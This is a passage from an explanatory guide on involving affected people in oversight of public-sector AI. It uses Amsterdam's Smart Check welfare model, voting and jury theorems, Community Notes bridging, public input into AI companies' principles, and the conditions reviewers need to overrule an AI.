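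The agency could combine the methods by filling half the seats by lot from its claimants, letting community organisations name the other half, and requiring the panel to consider responses to an open call. The panel would also need technical experts, but not in place of claimants. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, an advisory council on algorithms, consists of academic experts. They can judge whether a bias test is sound, but are less likely than claimants to know how a stopped payment affects a family.

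### What they may decide

Some seemingly technical questions are about whose interests matter more. In one set of results from the first version of Smart Check, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, which seems unfair to non-Dutch people. Yet among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch, which seems unfair to the Dutch. If one group's applications warrant investigation more often, closing one of these gaps tends to widen the other.

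The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because needless investigations harm people. That choice is reasonable, but data scientists have no special authority to make it. Affected people could also decide which data the system may not use, how many innocent people it may flag to find one real error, and what test result would oblige the operator to stop. Groot Wassink applied a condition of this last kind to Smart Check, stopping it when the city could not show that it met the requirement to prevent unintended discrimination.

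How much influence people have also depends on what happens when the operator disagrees with them.

| Power | What an objection does | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The operator hears it | Quick, and can improve details | The operator can ignore it |
| Duty to answer | The operator must reply with reasons before it decides | Creates a record that courts, politicians and journalists can use | A well-written refusal is enough |
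| Co-decision | The plan needs the agreement of both sides | The operator has to negotiate | Can end in deadlock, and participants share the blame for failures |
| Veto | The plan stops | The operator cannot proceed over the group's objection | Can block an improvement |

The Participation Council had only the first of these powers. It could get age removed from the model but could not prevent the pilot. With a veto, it could have stopped the pilot, but vetoes also carry a risk. Suppose the benefits agency's staff would wrongly refuse 5,000 people a year without AI and 4,000 with it. If claimants vetoed the AI, another 1,000 people a year would lose money they were owed.

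A limited veto would reduce this risk. The panel could block particular uses of data, or suspend the whole plan for six months while the agency answered the panel's objections and an elected body made the final decision. How much power people need depends on what the system can do to them. For software that copies figures from payslips, consultation is probably enough. If the agency wants to predict which claimants will commit fraud, claimants should at least be able to suspend the plan.

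### WeBuildAI, a rule that its users wrote

In WeBuildAI, a project they described in 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues went further than consultation and let people write the rule that an algorithm would follow. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to organisations that distribute it. Someone has to decide which organisation receives each donation. Choosing a nearby one saves the volunteer time, but a more distant one may serve people in greater need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's staff all had an interest in how the service made that trade-off.

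The participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. Software used each person's choices to model that person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, then choose whether the rule or the model represented them better. When a donation came in, every participant's model would rank the possible recipients, and a voting rule would combine the rankings into recommendations for the staff.

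Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs. The researchers also found that people considered the process fairer, that the algorithm distributed food more fairly, and that building it exposed inconsistencies in how staff had made decisions. The experiment shows that people without technical training can set an algorithm's priorities in detail.

It was also a much easier setting than welfare fraud, because everyone involved wanted the food to reach people who needed it and nobody risked an investigation. The method also assumes there will be an algorithm. A claimant who thinks the city should not score welfare applicants at all cannot say so by choosing which of two applicants to investigate. An operator should therefore decide whether to use AI before asking people to design the rule.

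### What support they need

People can only judge a system they understand, and the Smart Check team found it hard to explain its project and variables clearly. Participants need plain-language documents, time to discuss them without the operator in the room, access to test results, and an adviser who works for them. De Zwart advised the city, and the Participation Council might have benefited from its own adviser with the same skills.

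They should also be paid. Amsterdam gave members of its Participation Council a monthly allowance, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), the decision that abolished the council. Paying 15 people €50 an hour for 40 hours each would cost €30,000, less than 6% of what Amsterdam estimates it spent on Smart Check. Interpreters, childcare and an independent adviser would cost extra.

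Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban likewise ask agencies to set aside staff, time and money for oversight, and to build tools that give people understandable information at the right moment. They want agencies to train the people who oversee AI and give them enough time and support to overturn its decisions. They acknowledge that existing research does not show which oversight methods work best in benefits agencies or what the training should contain, so agencies would have to monitor their own arrangements to find out.

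### Green's two stages

Green proposes institutional oversight for high-stakes decisions. In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying its plan to use an algorithm. Green would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the algorithm became. For other uses, the agency has to consider in its report how much the decision depends on human discretion, and whether rigorous, transparent tests show that the algorithm is good enough for the stakes.

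If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm can do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. In the cases between, Green's default is to leave the decision to people, and the agency may add the algorithm only if experiments show that it helps people decide better.

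Green suggests running these experiments first with members of the public, because that is quick and carries little risk, and then with the professionals who would use the system. The report must also explain how the agency will monitor human oversight after launch, for example by tracking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and cannot use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on the proposed uses, impacts and governance of a surveillance technology before using it. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting, then approves or rejects the proposal.

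For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the American notice-and-comment procedure. Under this procedure, an agency announces a proposed rule, invites comments, and explains how the final rule takes account of them. Courts often check whether the agency has done this. In the terms of the table above, this is a duty to answer, and it gives the public less power than the Cambridge ordinance because the agency still makes the decision.

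### Delay, indifference and capture

This procedure could delay useful systems. With the figures used earlier, waiting six months for approval would mean 500 more wrong refusals if the AI is better than the staff. If it is worse, the delay protects people. The agency cannot know which is true until it has done the tests that Green's first stage requires, so much of the delay is time it should have spent anyway. Consultation doesn't have to take long either. Amsterdam's three meetings with the Participation Council took place over about six months of a four-year project. For an urgent system, the agency could seek temporary approval for a small trial that ends automatically unless the approving body renews it.

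Most voters do not claim welfare, and they might accept an unfair system if it saves public money. Elected councillors may also hear about a system too late. Members of Amsterdam's city council learned of the Smart Check pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and one councillor, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote. A public vote therefore cannot replace a separate role for claimants. The elected body could be required to answer claimants' objections before it decides, or to obtain their agreement for the most intrusive uses.

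Organised interests may also capture the process. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil society groups, describes intense pressure from industry and the German government during negotiations to amend the EU's AI Act. It also criticises the European Commission for relying heavily on discussions with industry and holding no proper public consultation. The groups were campaigning against the amendments, so this is one side's account. Still, vendors have the same incentive to influence a city's review as industry had to influence the negotiations. Panels could require everyone who gives evidence to declare who pays them.

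The operator can also capture a panel by choosing its members, controlling its budget or closing it down. Amsterdam's city council voted to abolish the Participation Council in January 2024, two months after Smart Check ended. The city said an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, and that the city would consult organisations representing claimants while it prepared a replacement. There is no evidence that Smart Check was the reason. Still, a panel can criticise an operator more easily if the operator cannot dissolve it, so panel members should have fixed terms and the budget should come from outside the operator.

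### Impact assessments and surveillance boards

Several governments already require part of this procedure. Some require the operator to complete an impact assessment, a written study of how a system might affect people, before using the system. Some American cities instead require elected councillors to approve surveillance technology, and a few have boards to advise the councillors. These arrangements differ most in whether anyone outside the operator can reject a system.

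| Arrangement | Role of affected people | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's algorithmic impact assessment | The department reports whom it consulted | Senior officials or ministers, for higher-risk systems |
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | Optional | No outside body has to approve the assessment first |
| Cambridge's surveillance ordinance | Can read the report and attend a public meeting | The city council |
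| Oakland's privacy commission | Can speak at its meetings | The city council, after hearing the commission's advice |

In Canada, a federal department that wants to automate decisions about people must complete a questionnaire. The answers place the system at one of four levels, according to how seriously it could affect people's rights, health or finances and how easily they could recover. The department publishes the results, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as having a person make the final decision. A fixed scale makes it harder for a department to play down a risky project. But the department scores its own system, and claimants who disagree with an answer cannot change it.

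Article 27 of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires the EU's assessment when public authorities use high-risk systems, or when an organisation uses one to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices. The assessment must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, but the operator does not have to speak to them. Under Recital 96, operators "could involve" the groups' representatives, along with independent experts and civil society organisations.

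The European Union kept the assessment requirement when it amended the Act in 2026, but delayed it. For high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits, the duty now begins on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring the systems they already use into line. The amendments also let an operator reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, a separate study that privacy law often requires. They provide for a standard questionnaire to simplify the work.

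EDRi fears that operators will submit their data protection studies and skip everything else, although avoiding duplication is sensible. Those studies tend to concentrate on data security, and an AI system can harm people without misusing their data. For example, the benefits agency could store every record securely while its software treated back payments as income. EDRi wants the new questionnaire to make operators also examine matters such as access to services, imbalances of power and whether people can challenge the outcome.

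The American arrangements give outsiders more control. In Cambridge, elected councillors can reject a proposal. Oakland, California, adds a standing privacy commission that examines proposals and advises the council before it votes. A permanent commission can build expertise and remember what a department promised last time. But these rules cover surveillance technology, so an algorithm that calculates benefits could fall outside them. Council and commission members also represent the city as a whole, and the people the police watch most closely may have no seat.

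### Participation without power

Critics of participation warn that an operator can consult affected people to make a decision look legitimate without letting them influence it. The American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein argued in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that participation without a shift in power lets officials claim they considered every side while only some sides benefit.

Amsterdam did some of this. Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation played a crucial role in developing Smart Check, but the Participation Council, which represents claimants, had asked the city to stop the project. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model, lists its expected advantages and the city's impact assessments but leaves out the council's objections.

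Something similar happened with the AI Act. Green describes how 62 civil society organisations called for bans on several uses of AI before the European Commission published its proposal. The proposal allowed most of these uses and classified them as high-risk.

Defenders of participation can fairly reply that even weak influence is worth having. The Participation Council got age removed from the model, and the concerns it put on record were similar to those that city councillors raised when the project ended. If it had refused to meet the developers, the city might have tested a worse model. But this argument supports consultation only as a way of improving a system. The Participation Council wanted no system at all, and it was the pilot's result that finally persuaded the city to end the project.

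People invited to take part can protect themselves by asking which decisions are still open and what will happen if they disagree. They can also insist that the operator publish their objections alongside its own case. If the important decisions have already been made, they may achieve more by campaigning from outside the process. Green notes that American bans on facial recognition and predictive policing followed determined local campaigns, which government agencies resisted. Participants should also be free to leave, as the Participation Council did, so that the operator cannot claim their approval.

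### When the system has no single community

Smart Check affected people who applied for welfare in one city, so Amsterdam knew whom to ask. A general-purpose model has no such obvious community. Its developer may not know that a benefits agency is using it to draft refusal letters, and many of the people it affects, such as claimants who receive those letters, never use it themselves.

The organisation that puts the model to a particular use is better placed to find the people affected. A benefits agency knows that its refusal letters go to claimants, and can involve them before it adopts the model for those letters. If it later wants the same model to recommend refusals, it should consult them again, because the risks are different even though the software has not changed. Complaints after launch can reveal groups that the agency missed.

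The developer still makes some choices, such as how the model behaves when it is unsure and what it refuses to do. A panel of randomly chosen members of the public could advise on these, but it might include nobody who has had a benefits claim refused. The developer would therefore also need to hear from the panels its customers set up. If claimants in several cities reported that the model confused back payments with income, the developer could fix a fault that each agency might otherwise have thought only it had.

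## Combine differing judgments without losing the minority view

Panels of claimants and teams of reviewers often disagree, so an operator needs a rule for combining their judgments into one decision. Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes and the rule lets someone who notices a problem act on it. When people disagree about values, the rule also determines whose view prevails.

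### Why three reviewers can catch fewer errors than one

Suppose three officers at the invented benefits agency check every refusal, and each catches 40% of the AI's errors. Suppose also that the officers miss errors independently, so one officer missing an error doesn't make another more likely to miss it.

Under a majority rule, the agency reconsiders a refusal if at least two of the three officers object. The chance that all three object to a wrong refusal is 0.4³, or 6.4%. The chance that exactly two object is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or 28.8%, because any one of the three could be the officer who misses the error. The majority rule therefore catches 35.2% of errors, fewer than the 40% one officer would catch alone. In another 43.2% of wrong refusals, one officer spots the error but the other two outvote that officer.

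If any one objection is enough to send the case on, an error gets through only when all three officers miss it. That happens 0.6³, or 21.6%, of the time, so this rule catches 78.4% of errors.

It also produces more false alarms. If each officer wrongly flags 10% of the correct refusals, the chance that at least one of them flags a given correct refusal is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The chance that at least two do is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The table applies these rates to the agency's 4,000 wrong refusals and 16,000 correct ones.

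| Rule | Wrong refusals caught | Correct refusals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| At least two of three object | 1,408 | 448 |
| Any one of three objects | 3,136 | 4,336 |

If the agency reversed every refusal that any officer flagged, it would have 5,200 wrong decisions, up from 4,000. An objection should therefore lead to a closer review of the case rather than an automatic reversal. The reviewing officer would examine 7,472 cases instead of 20,000, and 42% of those refusals would be wrong.

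The majority rule is better when there is no time for a second look, or when the objection could hurt someone. For example, the agency should require at least two of the officers to agree before it accuses a claimant of fraud, because otherwise one officer's mistake could leave a family without income.

### When reviewers miss the same errors

If all three officers miss the same errors, both rules catch 40%, the same as one officer alone. Most teams are probably in between. Suppose half of the agency's errors are visible in the file, and each officer catches 80% of those. Nobody catches the other half, which involve back payments that the file does not identify. Each officer still catches 40% overall, but the any-objection rule catches only 49.6%, and hiring more officers could never raise that above 50%.

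*Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why people may not judge independently even if they vote in secret and never discuss the case. They may have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same way of thinking, or worked in the same noisy room. At the benefits agency, the AI's recommendation is another shared influence. If it makes one officer overlook a mistake, it may do the same to the other two.

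The agency could make the officers less likely to make the same mistakes by giving them different information. One might judge the claim without seeing the AI's recommendation, another might check the bank records, and the third might telephone the claimant. The agency could then test the team on claims whose correct answers it knows. If each officer alone catches 40% of the errors and together they catch 75%, their errors are close to independent. If together they catch only 45%, they mostly miss the same errors, and the extra officers add little.

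### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known argument for majority voting in 1785. His theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter independently has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is more than one half, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and almost certain to be right with enough voters. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability of a correct majority is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*.

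If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority vote of five 68.3%. When each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each officer catches 40% of errors, a majority vote of three officers catches 35.2% and a majority vote of five catches 31.7%.

An agency could easily overlook this, because its officers are right about most refusals. They recognise 90% of the correct refusals and 40% of the wrong ones, which makes them right 80% of the time overall. A panel of three deciding by majority would be right 84.8% of the time. The agency could truthfully report that using a panel had improved accuracy, even though the panel caught 192 fewer wrong refusals than a single officer would. Later versions of the theorem avoid this problem by requiring voters to be right more than half the time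 in each kind of case, such as trials of guilty defendants and trials of innocent ones.

Large groups can also be wrong when the evidence they share is misleading. *Jury Theorems* describes a more realistic version of the theorem, in which adding voters still helps but the group's accuracy levels off below 100%. For example, a thousand officers reading the same incomplete file would mostly make the same mistake.

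### Disagreements about facts and about values

Condorcet's theorem assumes there is a correct answer. If three officers independently estimate a claimant's monthly income at £900, £1,000 and £1,150, averaging their estimates makes sense because the high and low errors partly cancel out.

Suppose the agency instead asks three people how many innocent claimants it may investigate to find one case of fraud. They answer one, two and 30. The average is 11, which none of them supports, and there is no reason to think it is closer to the truth than any of their answers. The person who said one may have been through an investigation, while the person who said 30 may care more about public money. Averaging their answers hides this disagreement without resolving it.

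Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. *Jury Theorems* points out that Condorcet's reasoning could apply to these questions if they do. This holds even if a society creates its own moral facts, as long as those facts exist before the vote. But the agency would also need to know that its voters are usually right about moral questions, and it has no known correct answers to test them against. A vote can still be a fair way to settle a question of values because everyone gets an equal say, but it does not show that the losing side was mistaken.

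Many decisions involve both kinds of question. Whether to stop a payment depends on how likely the claimant is to be ineligible, and on how much worse it is to stop a payment wrongly than to make one wrongly. The agency should ask these two questions separately. Officers can estimate the likelihood, and the agency can check their estimates against later evidence. Claimants and elected representatives should decide the second question.

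### Jury learning, where the operator chooses whose views count

Developers often train an AI system to recognise abusive comments by paying several people to label each one and keeping the majority's label. This discards the dissenting labels, so the system learns only the majority's view. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose a five-step method that keeps each person's labels and makes the operator say whose views should count.

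1. The developer collects labels along with information about the people who gave them. The researchers used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280, on a scale from 0 for harmless to 4 for extremely toxic.
2. A model learns to predict how each of those people would rate a new comment, based on its text, the groups they belong to and their own past ratings.
3. The operator fills the seats of a jury, usually 12, by characteristics such as gender, race and political views.
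4. The system randomly draws 100 juries that fit this description. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury, then takes the median of those averages. A result of 1 or more counts as toxic.
5. The operator can see how many juries would have decided differently, and the smallest change in the seats that would reverse the result.

The number of jury seats a group gets can decide the outcome. Suppose every juror from a religious minority would rate a comment 4, and everyone else would rate it 0. If the minority has two seats, the average is 0.67 and the comment stays up, but a third seat raises the average to 1 and the comment counts as toxic. An operator can also change the jury to suit the subject, for example by adding women when a comment is about women.

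The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed the choices of 16. The share of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of labellers, and the juries changed an average of 13.6% of a standard system's decisions. The changes were concentrated among the comments that people disagreed about most. These results show that a jury's make-up affects decisions, but not that the new decisions were better.

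The model also predicted individual ratings more accurately. Its average error was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for the standard system. For Black labellers, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

The jurors are only predictions, though. They never see the comment, so they cannot discuss it or change their minds. Whoever allocates the seats could also leave out the people a comment targets. Gordon and colleagues suggest publishing the make-up of each jury so that people can object to it, and warn that a platform might use juries to avoid blame for its decisions. An operator could reduce the risk of leaving out targeted people by letting a panel of affected people, chosen by the methods in the previous section, allocate the seats.

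### Bridging-based ranking, where opponents have to agree

Bridging-based ranking favours things that have support from people with different views. Its best-known use is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write notes that correct or add context to posts and other users rate how helpful the notes are. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.

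At its core is a model that predicts how a rater *u* will rate a note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general level of ratings, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater tends to be. The terms *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The term *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after adjusting for generosity and viewpoint. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

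Suppose 90% of raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10% have a viewpoint of −1. Everyone is equally generous, and *μ* is 0.3. All of the first group rate note A helpful and all of the second group rate it unhelpful, while 80% of each group rate note B helpful. Note A would win a simple vote, with 90% support against 80%. But if note A's *f*ₙ is 0.5 and its *i*ₙ is 0.2, the model predicts its ratings exactly, as 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. Note B's support does not depend on viewpoint, so its *f*ₙ is 0 and its *i*ₙ is 0.5, and it is the only one of the two notes that appears.

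The real calculation is stricter because it penalizes large values when fitting them to the ratings. The penalty on *i*ₙ is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoints, so the software attributes support to viewpoint where it can. According to *Needs More Ratings*, this has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes other safeguards X uses, such as detecting groups of raters who act together.

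*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the software learns raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone, and that outsiders can reproduce its decisions from public code and data. Learning viewpoints this way avoids collecting sensitive information about raters' politics.

But bridging protects a minority only if the model can distinguish its views from the majority's. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X keeps viewpoints on a single scale to avoid reading too much into sparse data, though it expects to add more dimensions as the data grow. Suppose deaf users, who are spread across the political spectrum, all find a note about sign language misleading. The note can still pass if hearing users on both sides like it.

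An accurate note can also stay hidden because one side dislikes it. The designers accepted this risk, explaining in *Birdwatch* (2022) that they cared more about keeping poor notes out than about showing every good one. That makes sense when choosing what to show millions of people, but it would be a bad way to look for wrong refusals, where the one person who objects may be right.

The benefits agency could use bridging to sort suggestions from claimants and caseworkers. A clearer form might win support from both groups, and the agency could adopt it quickly. The agency should also publish the suggestions that claimants strongly support and caseworkers reject, because those may concern its most serious faults.

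### Deliberation followed by a vote

Discussion can bring out information that a simple vote would miss. If one officer has phoned the employer and learned that a payment was for work done months ago, the other two can change their minds when they hear this. *Jury Theorems* describes deliberation as a way of sharing sources, which is more useful when members start with different ones.

People risk adopting each other's opinions without learning anything new. If two officers copy the most senior one, the three catch 40% of the errors, the same as one officer alone. Discussion can also push a group towards a more extreme position.

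The agency can reduce these risks by organising the discussion in stages. First, each officer writes down a judgment and the reasons for it, without seeing the others'. The officers then share their evidence, starting with anyone who disagrees with the rest. They discuss which facts would settle the matter and find out what they can. Finally, they vote in secret, and anyone who still disagrees can attach a short explanation to the decision. If an officer objects in the first stage, the case should get a closer look even if that officer later gives way. Appeal panels can work the same way.

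When panel members disagree about values, more evidence may not resolve the disagreement. Discussion can still reveal that some of them misunderstood the proposal, or that they disagree about less than they thought. The panel then votes on whatever disagreements remain, and the written dissent gives the operator specific objections to answer. If the panel approves a fraud check by nine votes to three, and the three have all lost income to a mistaken investigation, their reasons could lead the agency to keep paying people while it investigates.

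### What AI companies have done with public input

AI companies have tried several of these ideas when writing the principles that guide their models. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, worked with a research organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, to train a model on principles from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

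The participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275. Software then divided the participants into two groups, each made up of people who tended to vote alike. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that agreed.

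Multiplying the two groups' support rates makes it hard for the larger group to get its way alone. A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.57, while one with 86% in both scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second would get in. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The criticism is partly right, because the formula protects only groups that the software identifies, and a small minority scattered across both groups could lose every vote.

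Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own, keeping everything else the same. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability, and performed about as well as the other in language and mathematics. It was two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. The researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles.

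The researchers made the final decisions. They chose the cut-off so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own, merged similar statements, and removed requests that they thought training could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity. Anthropic later drew on the project to add a principle about respecting disability rights for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI tried a different method for its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, and explained the rankings. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about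 political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some after internal review, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, or measure how the changes affected a model's behaviour. It also focused on preferences that people shared and left disagreements between people for later research.

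*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in January, preserved more of those disagreements. It includes about 15,000 criteria for good responses to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of the criteria and were given others, and they rated how much each one mattered from −10 to 10. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views.

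One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary, and another is that it should explain the Islamic context. The short version leaves out both, so a developer who used only that version would not know that people had disagreed about how to handle religion.

In a test, 982 people preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The researchers also used the criteria to score five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and all scored above 50%. This scoring measured how well the models matched the participants' preferences but did not change the models.

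Anthropic has since collected opinions on a much larger scale. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. Anthropic says it uses such research to change Claude's behaviour, but the participants did not vote on its principles. The study invited only Claude users, so it left out people whom Claude affects but who don't use it.

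The companies still make the final decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from across the company approve it. Public feedback has led to many changes, but the public cannot require one. A company could give participants more influence by promising to adopt any principle that passes a published threshold, or to explain publicly why not.

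People may not always need to agree on one set of principles. OpenAI suggests that future work could create several default behaviours for people with different values. That might work for how a model discusses religion with users, but claimants cannot each choose the rule a benefits agency uses to judge them.

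## Give reviewers the power, information and time to overrule the AI

A team of reviewers helps claimants only if it can act on its views, however it combines them. Laws and policies often ask for reviewers with "meaningful" authority, but an operator can claim to meet that standard just by naming somebody. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that are easier to check. It starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, which requires a reviewer to have the power to change what happens (causal power), enough knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), control over their own attention and actions (self-control), and a genuine aim of reducing the risk (fitting intentions).

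| Condition | What the benefits agency must supply | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to stop a refusal before the letter goes out, and permission to use it | Managers block overrides, or the software sends the letter anyway |
| Epistemic access | The claimant's evidence, the AI's reasons and a list of its known faults | The officer sees only a score |
| Self-control | Enough time for each file, and work varied enough to hold attention | The officer approves file after file without reading them |
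| Fitting intentions | Targets that reward finding errors | The officer's bonus depends on clearing files |

Sterz and colleagues drew these conditions from philosophy, psychology and law, and did not test whether meeting them helps reviewers catch more errors. They also leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the system. An agency could therefore meet all four conditions and still have officers who miss most errors. The physicians who classified heart sounds were free to disagree with the AI, yet most did not report that it had got worse. The conditions are most useful for working out why reviewers did badly in a test.

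### Power to change the decision

A reviewer cannot reduce a risk if they can only watch or if their controls do nothing. Sterz and colleagues call such controls pseudo-options. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace where the reviewer's actions are ignored by default.

*TechDispatch #2/2025*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, lists 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight. Two are that reviewers have the authority to decide and that they have a workable way to override the system. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could officially override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or banned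 overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

Outside experts can lack power too. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

The benefits agency could check its officers' power to overrule the AI by tracing 20 recent overrides to find out how many a manager reversed and how long the payments took. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish between whether a reviewer is able to intervene and whether intervening is practical. An officer may have permission to reverse a refusal but, on a busy day, have little time for the four forms and signature it requires.

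Officers also need a way to report problems they can't fix within a single file, such as software that treats every back payment as income. Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers of oversight, in which some people correct individual outputs, others watch the whole system and can redesign or retrain it, and others enforce the law and contracts. The agency should name the person who can pause refusals and let officers contact that person directly.

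Reviewers can misuse their power. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist reviewer of university applications who overrules the AI whenever it ranks people of colour highly. A second reviewer could check a random sample of each reviewer's decisions. The sample should include decisions that agree with the AI as well as overrides, so that reviewers who disagree with it do not attract more scrutiny than those who always accept its output.

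### Information about the case and the AI

Gaube and colleagues ask whether the reviewer has the right information, can notice it, and interprets it correctly. Suppose a claimant's account shows £3,000 arriving in May, and the AI counts it as monthly income. If the payslip showing that the money was a back payment is not in the file, the reviewer lacks the information. If the payslip is on page 14 of a scanned document, the reviewer has it but may not notice it. If the reviewer reads the payslip but doesn't know that the agency's rules treat back payments differently, they can't interpret it correctly.

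The agency would need a different fix for each problem. It could ask claimants for the payslip, put unusual payments at the top of the screen, or train officers in the rules. The EDPS points out that explanations usually describe how a system handles routine cases, so buying a more detailed explanation of the AI's score might not help with any of these problems.

The EDPS also challenges the assumption that an AI will hand difficult cases to a person. A system may continue even when its output is very uncertain, unless its developers have built in a way for it to stop. The agency's contract could require the software to refer a claim when, for example, the income records conflict with what the claimant declared.

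Reviewers need to know what to do with the AI's output. In Spain's Basque Country, police used a questionnaire-based tool to predict severe violence by a partner, and judges later used it too. According to the EDPS, police and judges often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed them without question. The EDPS recommends training that includes examples of the system's failures and explains how to respond to them. Where there is no single right answer, reviewers also need criteria for judging whether a decision is good.

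### Time and attention

Reviewers need time to read the information they are given. The EDPS describes content moderators, often working for subcontractors and without mental health support, who have seconds to judge disturbing images flagged by software. Even reviewers with enough time may stop concentrating if the system is nearly always right. Sterz and colleagues point out that turning to other work can be rational when a system is reliable. Reviewers may also become careless if nothing bad happens for a while.

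Better job design can help reviewers stay alert. Sterz and colleagues recommend varied work, some autonomy and feedback on results. At the benefits agency, officers could alternate between checking the AI's refusals and deciding claims themselves, and learn the outcomes of appeals. Planted errors, described earlier as a way to test reviewers, can also help. Airport security software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work may also improve reviewers' intentions, because people who identify with the role see their contribution as meaningful.

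### How many reviewers the agency needs

The agency's AI refuses 20,000 claims a year. Reviewing them takes about 667 hours if an officer spends two minutes on each, and 5,000 hours at 15 minutes each. The table is based on the assumption that a full-time reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for checking files, after holidays, training and other duties.

| Minutes per refusal | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
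|---|---|---|
| 2 | 667 | 0.4 |
| 4.5 | 1,500 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 3.3 |
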